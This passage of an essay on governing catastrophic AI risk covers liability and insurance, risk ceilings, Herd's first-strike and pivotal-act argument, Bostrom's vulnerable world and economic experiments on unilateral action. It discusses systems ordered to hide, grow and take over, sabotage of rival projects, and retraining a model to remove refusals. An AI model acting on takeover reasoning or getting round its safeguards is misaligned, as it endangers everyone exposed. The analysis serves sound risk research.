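A rule against harm, strictly understood, penalises damage that has happened. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil bases the amount of punitive damages on harm that did not happen, using a reasonable person's estimate, at the time of the decision, of the expected harm that insurance could not cover. The court can collect these damages only because someone was injured in the clinical trial, so another firm that took the same 0.2% risk and injured no one would pay nothing.

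Trout's fee does not depend on an injury and is openly a tax on risk. Compulsory insurance goes further, because a developer may not release its system unless an insurer or its own investors agree to back the developer. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation in advance. The state would not tell developers how to build their systems, but they could no longer act first and pay for any harm later.

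In theory, putting a price on risk still differs from setting a ceiling, because anyone who pays may exceed the usual level of risk. For extinction the difference nearly vanishes, because the price is so high. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, before counting anyone not yet born. The price of a one in a million chance of extinction would then be $80 billion. Weil gives the example of a firm that takes this risk for a 50% chance of making $100 billion, which is a bad bet for the world. The firm's expected gain is $50 billion, so having to pay the full price would stop it.

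Under a shared ceiling of 1%, each of 100 equal holders was allowed a 0.01% chance, which would cost $8 trillion at full price. Hardly any firm could pay that, so charging the full price of extinction would limit risk much more strictly than the ceiling. Someone would also have to estimate the odds to set the price. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. That is a fair defence of juries, but a rule that needs the estimate no longer has the advantage of working without a forecast.

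### Imposing a risk on someone who has not agreed

Economists ask whether the person taking a risk bears the resulting losses, but a bystander may reasonably ask why anyone may impose the risk on her at all. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended strong property rights and a minimal state, took up this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why people should not be free to violate one another's rights as long as they compensate the victims. Part of his answer was that if anyone could break another person's arm and pay for it, everyone would live in fear of a broken arm, and those who escaped injury would receive nothing for the fear.

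Nozick also asked how unlikely a violation of someone's rights must be before people may risk it, and he found no clear cut-off in natural rights theory. A ban on every imposed risk would forbid driving, flying over houses and going to work with a cough. He concluded that people may prohibit activities that are too dangerous to others, but must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. For example, they must compensate an epileptic whom they forbid to drive, because he then has to pay for other ways of getting around. They owe nothing to a man forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, because he has lost nothing that other people rely on.

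Whether a limit on AI risk calls for compensation could depend on whom it binds and what they give up. A small state that had to stop its programme while large ones carried on would resemble an epileptic barred from driving, and could claim compensation for the influence it lost. A firm that had to stop gambling with everyone's lives, under a limit that also bound its rivals, would have a much weaker claim.

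Later work moved from single acts to whole systems of risk-taking. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. This works well for everyday risks. I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way, and we both benefit from the roads.

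AI development could pass Hansson's test if its gains reached the people it endangered and the same restraints applied to everyone. A project whose owner keeps the gains would fail, as would a hundred projects that each look tolerable but together threaten everyone. Weil wrote in a 2026 essay that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on "nonconsenting third parties". Liability gives those people a claim after they are harmed. Hansson's test also considers what they receive for being exposed to the risk even if nothing goes wrong, which a rule against harm does not address.

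### Goals for nuclear reactors

Other dangerous industries decide in advance how much risk is tolerable. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a goal that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people living near a reactor, should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year, the goal allows one reactor death a year per 2 million neighbours. The NRC also wants nuclear power to be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity.

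These figures guide the regulator but do not bind it. When the NRC revised its policy around 2000, it insisted that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. In 1998, an advisory committee had proposed making the frequency of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail, a fundamental goal. The committee had in mind a figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, according to a letter published by the NRC (2000). The NRC declined to make preventing severe core damage a fundamental goal. Some other countries set formal limits.

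A safety goal for each reactor doesn't limit the number of reactors. About 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, would have one such accident every 25 years on average. The world can survive that, so it can manage without a limit on the total risk from all reactors, but a risk of catastrophe would require one.

The goals are usable because engineers can estimate the risks the goals are meant to limit. Engineers know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core. They can then compare the result with thousands of reactor-years of operation.

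### Odds without a record

AI has no comparable record. To show by experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an activity carries no more than a 0.01% chance of catastrophe each time, a developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a single catastrophe. The trials would have to resemble the real activity, including its dangers, so a failure in any of them could itself be a catastrophe.

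The usual way to assess risk, multiplying the probability of a loss by its severity, also fails for existential catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies methods from safety engineering to frontier AI, notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite severity gives an infinite risk, so a one in a billion chance would look as bad as one in ten. An assessor must either put a finite value on extinction or set a ceiling on its probability.

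*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers usually base their criteria for accepting risk on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) ties its highest threshold to whether a system would "uniquely enable" a disaster scenario. Such a threshold identifies systems that need care, but it does not measure the probability of a catastrophe or set a limit on it.

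Many developers also judge a new system by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they choose different baselines. A developer that compares a new system only with its last release can call each addition small while the total risk keeps rising.

Newer proposals combine numerical risk tiers with scenarios that break the path to a disaster into steps, each with its own estimate. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but errors multiply. If a scenario has five steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the final figure could be more than 200 times too high or too low.

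Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Filan told Weil that many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10%, while Weil's example of a reckless release carried a one in a million chance. The figures differ partly because the first covers AI in general and the second a single system. But if a hundred systems shared a 10% risk equally, each would carry about 0.1%, still a thousand times Weil's figure.

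Such disagreement would directly affect the damages. If one expert told the clinical-trial jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2% and another said 0.0002%, the award should be $2 billion on the first estimate and $2 million on the second. Weil answers that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. But nobody can check whether juries are right on average about an event that has never happened.

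Poor estimates weaken a shared ceiling on risk as much as they weaken a price on it, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. If victims must prove that a developer ran a serious risk, the developer benefits from the experts' uncertainty. If the developer must show beforehand that its risk is below the ceiling, as nuclear operators must justify their reactors, the same uncertainty stops the project. When an error could be permanent, the burden should fall on the developer. Weil's insurers would also make the developer bear the uncertainty, because they charge more when a risk is unclear.

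A regulator that cannot measure the chance of catastrophe has to use signs it can measure, such as the computing power used to train a system or its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. It will then stop some harmless large projects and miss some dangerous small ones.

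## The view that fewer actors should hold the capability

Limits on risk and rules against harm both take the holders of a dangerous capability as given and try to change how they use it. A regulator that can measure computing power but not danger could instead use that measure to decide who may have a highly capable AI system. The argument for restricting access is that rules about conduct may all fail once enough people can gain by breaking them.

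### Why the worst holder tends to move first

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, sets out this danger in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), a post on LessWrong. He assumes alignment succeeds and expects the first very capable systems to follow orders instead of pursuing the good of humanity, because obedience looks easier to build and lets people correct mistakes along the way. He thinks obedience also suits the people who run AI projects, who tend to like power and prefer their own values to everybody else's.

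If these systems can improve themselves and nobody stops them from spreading, more and more people will control one. Herd asks how soon somebody will order a system to hide, grow stronger and take over. An early start might be decisive, because a system that keeps improving itself pulls further ahead of rivals that hold back. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if nobody did. Here the number of players keeps growing, and there is no second round in which to punish a betrayal.

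Suppose five holders each have a fifth of the world's resources. A first strike succeeds 60% of the time and destroys half of all resources. A successful striker takes what remains, and a failed one is left with nothing. On average the striker ends up with 0.6 × 0.5, or 30% of today's resources, compared with the 20% it has now, so it gains even though the world loses half of what it had. A holder with half the world's resources would lose on average from the same strike, while one with 1% would multiply its expected holdings by thirty.

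Many people would refuse such a bargain, and Herd thinks their refusal makes matters worse. Ethical holders hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the holder who minds it least tends to strike first and then controls the future.

Herd's worst actor wants to win and accepts mass destruction as a means of winning. He differs from a reckless principal like the ruler, who would gladly take a safer route to the same gain, and from the doomsday sect, because he wants something left to rule. A comparison of accidents with attempts to kill everyone therefore leaves him out. Share preservation already condemns what he does, because his victory would push one share towards 100%. A rule against harm also forbids the strike, but no court could enforce it against him once he had won.

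### Inventions that nobody can take back

Herd's argument depends on an advantage in going first, but Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a danger that can arise simply because many actors hold a capability. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of hard-to-produce material. If anybody could have made one from common materials, Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

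Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, and people have the usual wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

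Some people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Nick Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and every order of magnitude in between seems about equally likely. On that assumption, 1,200 successful attackers would be certain to kill at least 15% of humanity. The chance would still be 92% with 600 attackers, 49% with 12, and 21% with one. If a fixed fraction of holders are attackers, halving the number of holders would reduce the risk just as little, but cutting it from many thousands to a handful might leave no attackers among them.

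Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) applies this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every task. Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet, but if one exists, an ASI could find it and explain it to any user who asks, without escaping human control. His example of such a user is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse and killed dozens of people, but their attacks had limited success, and AI could supply the competence they lacked.

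Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection will fail as more people get systems of their own. Armed forces and some open-source developers will want fewer restrictions. He reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model so that it gave far more dangerous help. Nielsen also argues that understanding the world is a clear goal that anyone can pursue alone, whereas restrictions work only if people agree on them and keep agreeing.

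Nielsen also blames alignment research for speeding up AI development. Training on human feedback, a technique Christiano developed, made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market and so helped to start the race for stronger systems. Nielsen raises a good objection to his own argument, which is that someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin, yet laws and institutions improved enough to prevent it. He thinks it would be foolish to assume they will improve fast enough again.

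### The protective first move

If the danger is that more actors get the capability, the first group with a very capable system could try to prevent anyone else from building one, which writers on AI risk call a pivotal act. Herd originally thought the first group would probably not attempt one. An early system would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it.

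A commenter on his post saw a contradiction. If the first strike wins, it is a pivotal act, and a well-meaning group could have carried it out. If nobody is strong enough to stop others from building new systems, neither is the villain who strikes first, and somebody will eventually displace him.

Herd accepted that both moves need the same capabilities. He replied that a protective move might be bloody, so people might put it off until it would be bloodier still, and the worst actor might then make it instead of the best. This is a good reply, because what a holder can do depends on what it is willing to do. If the only strike that would work kills 100 million people, a scrupulous government will not order it, however capable its AI. The commenter is still right about the early period, when one careful group might be far enough ahead to stop its rivals without much violence. After the discussion,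 Herd changed his forecast to say that the first groups would probably make the attempt, even at some risk.

The unilateralist's curse applies to protective moves as well. If five governments each estimate how likely a rival is to strike, the most frightened one moves first and sincerely calls its attack protective. If it put the danger at 40% when the truth was 5%, it has killed people to prevent an attack that was unlikely to happen. Its victims would have trouble telling it from a conqueror, since both would disable every rival.

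Another commenter recalled that the United States did not block the Soviet atomic programme during the four years when it alone had the bomb. This is weak evidence that a leader will let its rivals catch up. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb too, the Cold War arsenals grew to a peak of about 70,000 warheads.

### A handful of holders and thousands

Herd thinks humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". His nearest precedent is nuclear deterrence, which has held so far with nine nuclear states. The table shows how the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of holders if each independently has a 0.1% chance a year of causing one.

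| Number of holders | Catastrophe within a year | Within ten years | Within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Cutting 5,000 holders to five buys several decades, which is a great deal if people use the time to find something better.

But holders may behave differently when there are few of them. Bostrom points out that a handful of states able to launch a nuclear first strike is alarming if the reasons for striking would persuade an ordinary leader, and much less so if only one in a million such actors would choose to do it. If five governments each had a 2% annual chance of launching a surprise attack because they believed it would work, their joint risk would be 9.6% a year, about twice that of 50 holders at 0.1% each.

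Missile submarines helped free the superpowers from this pressure during the Cold War. Neither side could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a first attack, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a history in which submarines were easy to track. There would have been just as many nuclear states, but mutual fear could have set off a war.

Dividing growth fairly might calm a few AI holders in a similar way. When a commenter suggested a scheme for this, Herd agreed that it could reduce the urge to strike first and let a few holders jointly stop the capability from spreading further. He did not expect it to restrain "teenagers and other malcontents" if they got the capability.

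### What the excluded give up

People other than the few holders lose influence even if nobody takes anything from them. If the holders start with 10 of the world's 100 units of resources and AI multiplies theirs by ten while everyone else's stay the same, they end up with 100 of 190 units, or 53%. To restore the original shares, they would have to give away nine-tenths of their gains. Herd hopes that the first holders will halt the technology's further development and spread worldwide, use as little force as possible and share the benefits broadly. Nozick's principle that people disadvantaged by a ban should be compensated would require such sharing, but the excluded would have no way to enforce it.

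People might also lose their privacy, because Bostrom thinks that states might need to monitor everybody continuously to stop individuals from using a black-ball technology. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring would take less than 1% of world output. A global authority that could impose its will on any state would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow an alternative. Bostrom does not say whether the protection is worth these dangers.

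The few who keep the capability may also risk everyone's lives. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

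He also asks what the wartime leaders would have done if they had found a 1% chance of ignition that would take ten years to resolve. They might have gone ahead because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. Hardly anyone outside a secret project could have checked the estimate, and the billions of people at risk had no say. Restricting a capability to a few holders reduces the number of gambles but can exclude the people who would have objected to them.

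### When many holders would be safer

Nielsen shares Herd's fear but worries about concentrating power in AI companies. He would rather build governance and defences across the rest of society, though he admits he sees no complete path to success. A commenter under Herd's post defended having many holders on military grounds, arguing that if everyone else has capable AI too, an attacker will command far fewer resources than the defenders.

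Whether that protects them depends on how many more resources defence takes than attack. Let a be the amount of resources defenders need to stop each unit an attacker uses. An attacker with a share s of the world's resources beats everyone else combined if s × a is greater than 1 − s, which means s is above 1/(1 + a). If attack and defence take the same resources, the attacker needs more than half of the world's total. If defence takes ten times as much, the attacker needs about 9%, and if it takes a thousand times as much, about 0.1%.

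Defenders must also help one another. If 100 equal holders each protect only themselves, an attacker can overwhelm them one at a time once defending takes slightly more resources than attacking. Weak holders are a particular problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many organisations struggle with basic computer security, so better defensive tools may not reach them in time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites earlier work on cyber attacks in which extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. Share preservation would keep poor holders poor, so richer ones would have to pay for some of their protection.

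Herd doubts defence mainly because an attacker could grow in secret. The commenter answered that defenders can grow just as fast, and Herd replied that decent people would be slower to put everything into military production. An attacker that started with 0.1% of the world's resources and doubled them every month, while the others did not grow, would have as much as everyone else combined after ten months. Defenders would need to find it well before then or grow at a similar rate.

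Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, recommend several layers of imperfect defences, but point out that layers do not help if winning in one domain is enough for a takeover. An attacker who only wants to destroy has an easier task than one who wants to take over, because they do not need to control anything afterwards. Unlike rules that depend on intent, defences also protect against accidents, as when a vaccine protects people from a careless laboratory as well as from a murderer.

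Barten and Martin add that defenders, unlike attackers, have to obey the law. A security company can protect only its clients' systems, and police can act only once somebody has broken a law. The overconfident laboratory would not consider its own system a threat, so defenders might have no legal grounds to stop it. A shared limit on risk would give them those grounds before any harm occurred.

Recent research does not show that these conditions hold. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is very useful to judge whether attack or defence has the advantage overall, and instead examines how AI will shift the balance. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that there is no single balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and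 that AI may increase it. It also warns that tools built for defence can help attackers. Much of this work concerns computer networks, whose owners can usually repair the damage, so it is a poor guide to attacks that nobody could undo. Barten and Martin call the balance uncertain. Herd told them that the defences they discuss might add months to years of safety, but would not really work against AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level.

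The right number of holders may therefore differ from one capability to another. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Researchers would still get their DNA and keep most of the technology's benefits, so this restriction would sacrifice much less than leaving all advanced AI to five governments.

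## Whether information, payments or votes restrain the boldest: experiments

The five views rely on guesses about how people behave when any one of them can decide for everybody. Researchers can test some of these guesses by having volunteers play a small version of the problem for real money, or by asking professionals what they would do in a hypothetical case. Much of the evidence comes from games modelled on cooling the planet, because Weitzman developed the free-driver model for that problem.

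### A box that anyone can open

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested whether well-meaning people fall into the unilateralist's curse. (This is Joshua Lewis of New York University, not the Lewis who wrote about horsepox.) They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some presented a scenario to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges. Others were economic games with members of the public. Everyone who could act shared the same goal but had different information about whether acting would serve it.

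In one game, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private tip pointing to one of the boxes and learns the chance, from 51% to 100%, that the tip is right. Before seeing the tip, each member chooses a threshold, the lowest confidence at which they would insist on B.

Larger groups need higher thresholds. Suppose a tip's reliability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%, and all n members use the same threshold t. If the prize is in A, each member wrongly insists on B with probability (1 − t)², so the group opens the wrong box with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − t)²)^n. The best threshold satisfies t/(1 − t) = ((2 − t)/t)^(n − 1). The left side is the odds in favour of B from a tip that just reaches the threshold, and the right side is the odds against B if the other n − 1 members all stay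 silent. The solution is a threshold of 74% for three members, 89% for ten and 96% for forty.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than holding back, even though others may know more. People also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stops them from taking a step that looks worthwhile. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often.

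*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation of the box game, approximates the thresholds that participants chose. In a group of three, the average threshold is about 76% when the prize is one cent and 80% when it is a dollar. The average rises by only about one percentage point as the group grows from three to forty. The table uses these two averages and the formula above to estimate how often a group would open B when the prize is in A.

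| Group size | Everyone uses the best threshold | Everyone uses 76% | Everyone uses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| 10 | 12% | 45% | 34% |
| 40 | 6% | 91% | 80% |

A group of three does fairly well, but a threshold of 80% makes it too cautious. It misses a prize in B 26% of the time, compared with 17% at the best threshold. Large groups do very badly, although careful players would make fewer mistakes in a large group than in a small one. The real error rates are probably higher, because Baldava also estimates that thresholds vary widely from person to person, and the boldest member decides for the group.

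These results support Bostrom and his colleagues over the LessWrong essay that expected rational altruists to correct for the curse themselves. Altruists would have to raise their thresholds by about 22 points here to correct for it as the group grew from three to forty.

Fear of sole blame did reduce the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. Presumably someone in a group of three expects to carry the blame alone, while someone in a group of forty can hope that somebody else will act too. This gives some support to letting fewer actors hold a dangerous capability, since adding holders may make each of them less afraid of blame. Fear of blame is also the closest thing in these experiments to a rule against harm, because it works through what people expect to suffer after a bad outcome. Like the threat of a lawsuit, it stops deterring people when the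 risk is extinction.

### Six teams and one level

In the box game everyone wants the same thing. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested what happens when preferences differ, as in Weitzman's free-driver model. They recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, because countries also decide collectively. The instructions referred only to "production", not to the climate.

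In the main part of the experiment, six teams played together for 15 rounds. In each round, every team received 150 tokens and chose how much to produce, at a cost of 4 tokens per unit. The teams' combined production, G, applied to all of them. Two teams preferred a total of 2, two preferred 6 and two preferred 10, and each team lost 10 tokens for every unit by which G differed from its preferred total. A team that produced g units and preferred a total of G* therefore earned 150 − 4g − 10 × |G − G*| tokens.

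A team that prefers a total of 10 gains 10 tokens from each extra unit, at a cost of 4, until the total (G) reaches 10. The theory predicts that the two boldest teams will produce 10 units between them and the others will produce nothing. The six teams' combined earnings peak at 716 tokens a round, when G = 6. At G = 10 they are 620, or 87% of that maximum.

The students behaved almost exactly as predicted. The average level was 9.8, and the two boldest teams supplied 86% of it. Total earnings were 82% of the maximum possible, slightly less than predicted because the level varied from round to round.

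The 82% makes the loss look smaller than it was, because most of the earnings came from the 150 tokens that each team received at the start. If nobody had produced anything, the six teams would have earned 540 tokens a round. The technology could have added 176 tokens to that but added about 46, roughly a quarter of the potential gain. The two most cautious teams earned about 70 tokens each, compared with the 130 they would have earned if nobody had used the technology.

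In half of the sessions, teams could produce negative amounts to cancel what others had done. This brought the average level down to 5.97, almost exactly the best level. But total earnings fell to 34% of the best total, less than half of what the teams would have earned by doing nothing.

Theory predicted some waste, because the boldest teams would produce more, expecting others to cancel some of it, and the most cautious would cancel as much as they could. That contest alone should have cut earnings to 67% of the best possible. Teams escalated less than predicted, perhaps to avoid a contest, but this left them unable to guess what the others would do. The level was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or above in about 16%. All three kinds of team earned less than in the ordinary game.

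This result weakens Christiano's reply that a majority does not need to copy a reckless minority because the majority can stop them. The majority in this game had the power to offset what the minority did, but using that power left it worse off than putting up with the excess. Rival AI projects that sabotaged one another would resemble these teams. A majority that acted under one agreed plan could do much better, since most of the loss came from teams acting separately and guessing wrong.

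### The same level with a different bill

Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, repeated the game with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. Each group had three members, who preferred levels of 2, 6 and 10, and the costs and losses per unit were the same as in Bologna. The average level was 10.01, so the group outcome again matched the theory.

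The individual choices did not match the prediction. The predicted free driver produced only 6.40 units, 64% of the total, compared with 86% in Bologna. The player who preferred 6 produced 2.41, and even the one who preferred 2 produced 1.21. Cherry and colleagues therefore describe free driving as less extreme than the theory predicts, but this is true only of who paid for the production. The other two players produced 3.62 units between them, so the free driver needed to add only 6.38 to reach 10, very close to the 6.40 it produced.

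Differences in design could explain the gap between the studies. The Bologna teams kept the same group and the same preference for all 15 rounds, so the cautious teams could learn that the boldest would supply everything, and could then stop paying for it themselves. The Wyoming researchers reshuffled the groups and reassigned the preferences each round, so a player who wanted 2 units and did not trust a stranger to provide them had some reason to produce a little. The Wyoming players also decided alone, whereas each Bologna team could discuss its choice and had to agree on it.

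Players apparently learned very little restraint from rotating roles, even though each was sometimes the free driver and sometimes a victim. A player who held back could not expect the favour to be returned, because partners changed every round.

Cherry and colleagues also tried a version in which the level is the highest single choice instead of the sum, which is closer to a gamble with everyone's lives. On average, the free driver produced 9.11 units and the level was 9.48. The other two players together wasted about six units of production that had no effect on the level. In 39 of the 260 group rounds, mostly early in the experiment, somebody other than the intended free driver set the level, so one player's odd choice determined the result for all three.

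Giving the players unequal budgets lowered the level slightly, to 9.15. But when players could cancel one another's production, larger budgets raised the net level, from 3.64 when everyone had 100 tokens to 7.75 when everyone had 200. The effect came mainly from the boldest player, who spent more of the extra tokens than the most cautious player. If AI made the world much richer without changing anyone's share, the world might therefore move further towards what its boldest members want.

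### Paying the boldest to hold back

The free driver's victims lose more than the free driver gains, so they could pay it to stop. In the Bologna game, if the level were cut from 10 to 6, each of the two boldest teams would lose 40 tokens by missing its favourite level but save 8 tokens of production. Each would need a little over 32 tokens in compensation, or about 65 for the two. The other four teams would gain 40 tokens each, or 160 in all, which is more than enough to compensate them.

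A team that paid for the deal alone would lose, because it would pay about 65 tokens to gain 40. If two teams split the payment at 33 tokens each, each comes out 7 ahead. But the two teams that pay nothing each come out 40 ahead, so every team hopes that others will pay.

*Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested such payments with 264 students, including the 72 whose results were the comparison in the earlier paper. In the open version, any team could offer any other team a payment for a particular level of production. Everyone saw the offers, and the payment went through automatically if the receiving team complied.

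The structured version imitated the blocs of countries that negotiate together in climate talks. Only the cautious and middle teams could make offers, and they could offer only 34 or 70 tokens for a total level of 2 or 6. Each offer applied to both of the boldest teams, which had to comply together and then split the money equally. In theory, either version can reach the best level, but with six teams the old outcome, in which nobody pays, is also possible.

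| Six-team game | Average level | Total earnings per round | Percentage of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 6 | 716 | 100% |
| Nobody produces | 0 | 540 | 75% |
| Ordinary game | 9.8 | 586 | 82% |
| Teams can cancel one another | 6.0 | about 245 | 34% |
| Open side payments | 9.5 | 605 | 85% |
| Structured side payments | 8.2 | 633 | 88% |

Open payments made no statistically detectable difference. Structured payments raised total earnings by about 8% and closed about two fifths of the gap between the ordinary level and the best one.

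In the six-team games, players made offers in nearly every round of the open version and in 87% of rounds of the structured one. The problem was the quality of the offers, which Ghidoni and colleagues examined in the simpler two-team games. In the open version, 88% of the offers made to the bolder team would have benefited the sender, but only 28% would have benefited the receiver. Only 14 offers would have benefited both teams, and the receivers accepted six of them. In the structured version, 76% of the offers would have benefited both teams, and the receivers accepted most of those.

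With six teams, senders also had trouble agreeing on whom to pay. When teams made at least two offers to the boldest pair, all the offers went to just one of the two in 36% of cases, so the other could go on producing as before. The comparison between two-team and six-team games suggests that the short menu helped more than the bloc structure. With a menu, players don't have to find a price that both sides can accept.

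Messages between teammates showed little sign of confusion, and few mentioned fairness or spite. In about a third of the messages at the offer stage, teammates discussed how useless it was to make offers. Teams could not talk to one another, which may have made matters worse, since people in bargaining experiments typically reach efficient deals when they can talk freely. Governments and firms can talk for years, so they may do better than the Bologna teams did.

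A bystander could also pay the ruler not to take the 5% step. The step was worth 0.75 to him in expectation. If a bystander would lose 99 in a catastrophe, the step gives that bystander an expected loss of 4.95, so any payment between 0.75 and 4.95 would leave both better off. In theory this bargain is easier to strike than the one in the laboratory, and easier still if many bystanders share the payment.

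But the experiments left out several difficulties of paying real principals to be cautious. The software checked compliance and paid automatically, whereas a principal that promises to run less risk can accept the money and secretly skip a safety test. The researchers also set each team's preference and made it public. A real principal could exaggerate its appetite for risk to raise the price, and others could take up dangerous projects in order to be paid for dropping them. Since anyone who can act alone has to agree, the total payment grows with the number of bold holders, and one refusal defeats the purpose of paying the others.

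Payments also conflict with share preservation. If the deal works perfectly, a cautious team that contributes 33 tokens ends the round with 77, compared with 130 if the technology did not exist. The boldest teams end with about 131 each instead of 50. The payments would make the outcome efficient, but most of the gain would go to the players who had the power to do harm. Over many rounds, cautious principals who bought safety this way would hand a growing share of the world's resources to reckless ones.

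### Gambling with the group's tokens

In the cooling games, everyone knows what each level of cooling will do, so there is no chance of disaster. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) added that chance in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*. They put 104 students into groups of four, with 200 tokens in total per group, and told them that a loss was coming. Each token a member contributed protected 1% of what everyone had left, so 100 tokens would protect everything.

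Among 48 of the students, groups that fell short of 100 moved on to a second stage, in which any one member could deploy a risky technology for free. If it worked, everyone kept their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them. All four members knew the odds before they decided how much to contribute. The last column of the table shows a calculation of how often at least one of four members would deploy, assuming that they decide independently.

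| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups reaching 100 | Members who deployed | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 78 | 8% | – | – |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 79.5% | over 99% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15.3% | 49% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3.1% | 12% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 6.8% | 25% |

At 90%, deploying was usually a sensible bet. A group that contributed 65 tokens would keep 65% of its remaining money for certain, while the gamble kept 90% of it on average. At 10%, the gamble was the better bet on average only if a group contributed fewer than 10 tokens, and groups contributed about 95. Yet members deployed in 6 of 88 decisions (6.8%). At that rate, about one four-member group in four would have suffered from a member's decision to deploy, whether that member misunderstood, enjoyed the risk or wished the others ill. The numbers are small,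 so the difference between 3.1% and 6.8% could easily be chance.

The other members' reaction was more encouraging. When the technology was unlikely to work, groups contributed more than groups without it, and reached full protection four or five times as often. Cherry and colleagues had expected from theory that the technology would leave contributions unchanged or reduce them. They suggest that members feared someone would deploy it alone, and so contributed more to remove the reason for doing so.

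This supports part of Christiano's optimism, since the threat of a reckless minority brought the majority together. It also shows the limits of voluntary effort, as about three groups in five left the gamble open to anyone who wanted it, even at odds of 10%. The players could remove the temptation by contributing enough, because the technology was useful only as a substitute for their contributions. But a firm that expects to grow rich from a dangerous AI system would want to build it even if every other problem were solved.

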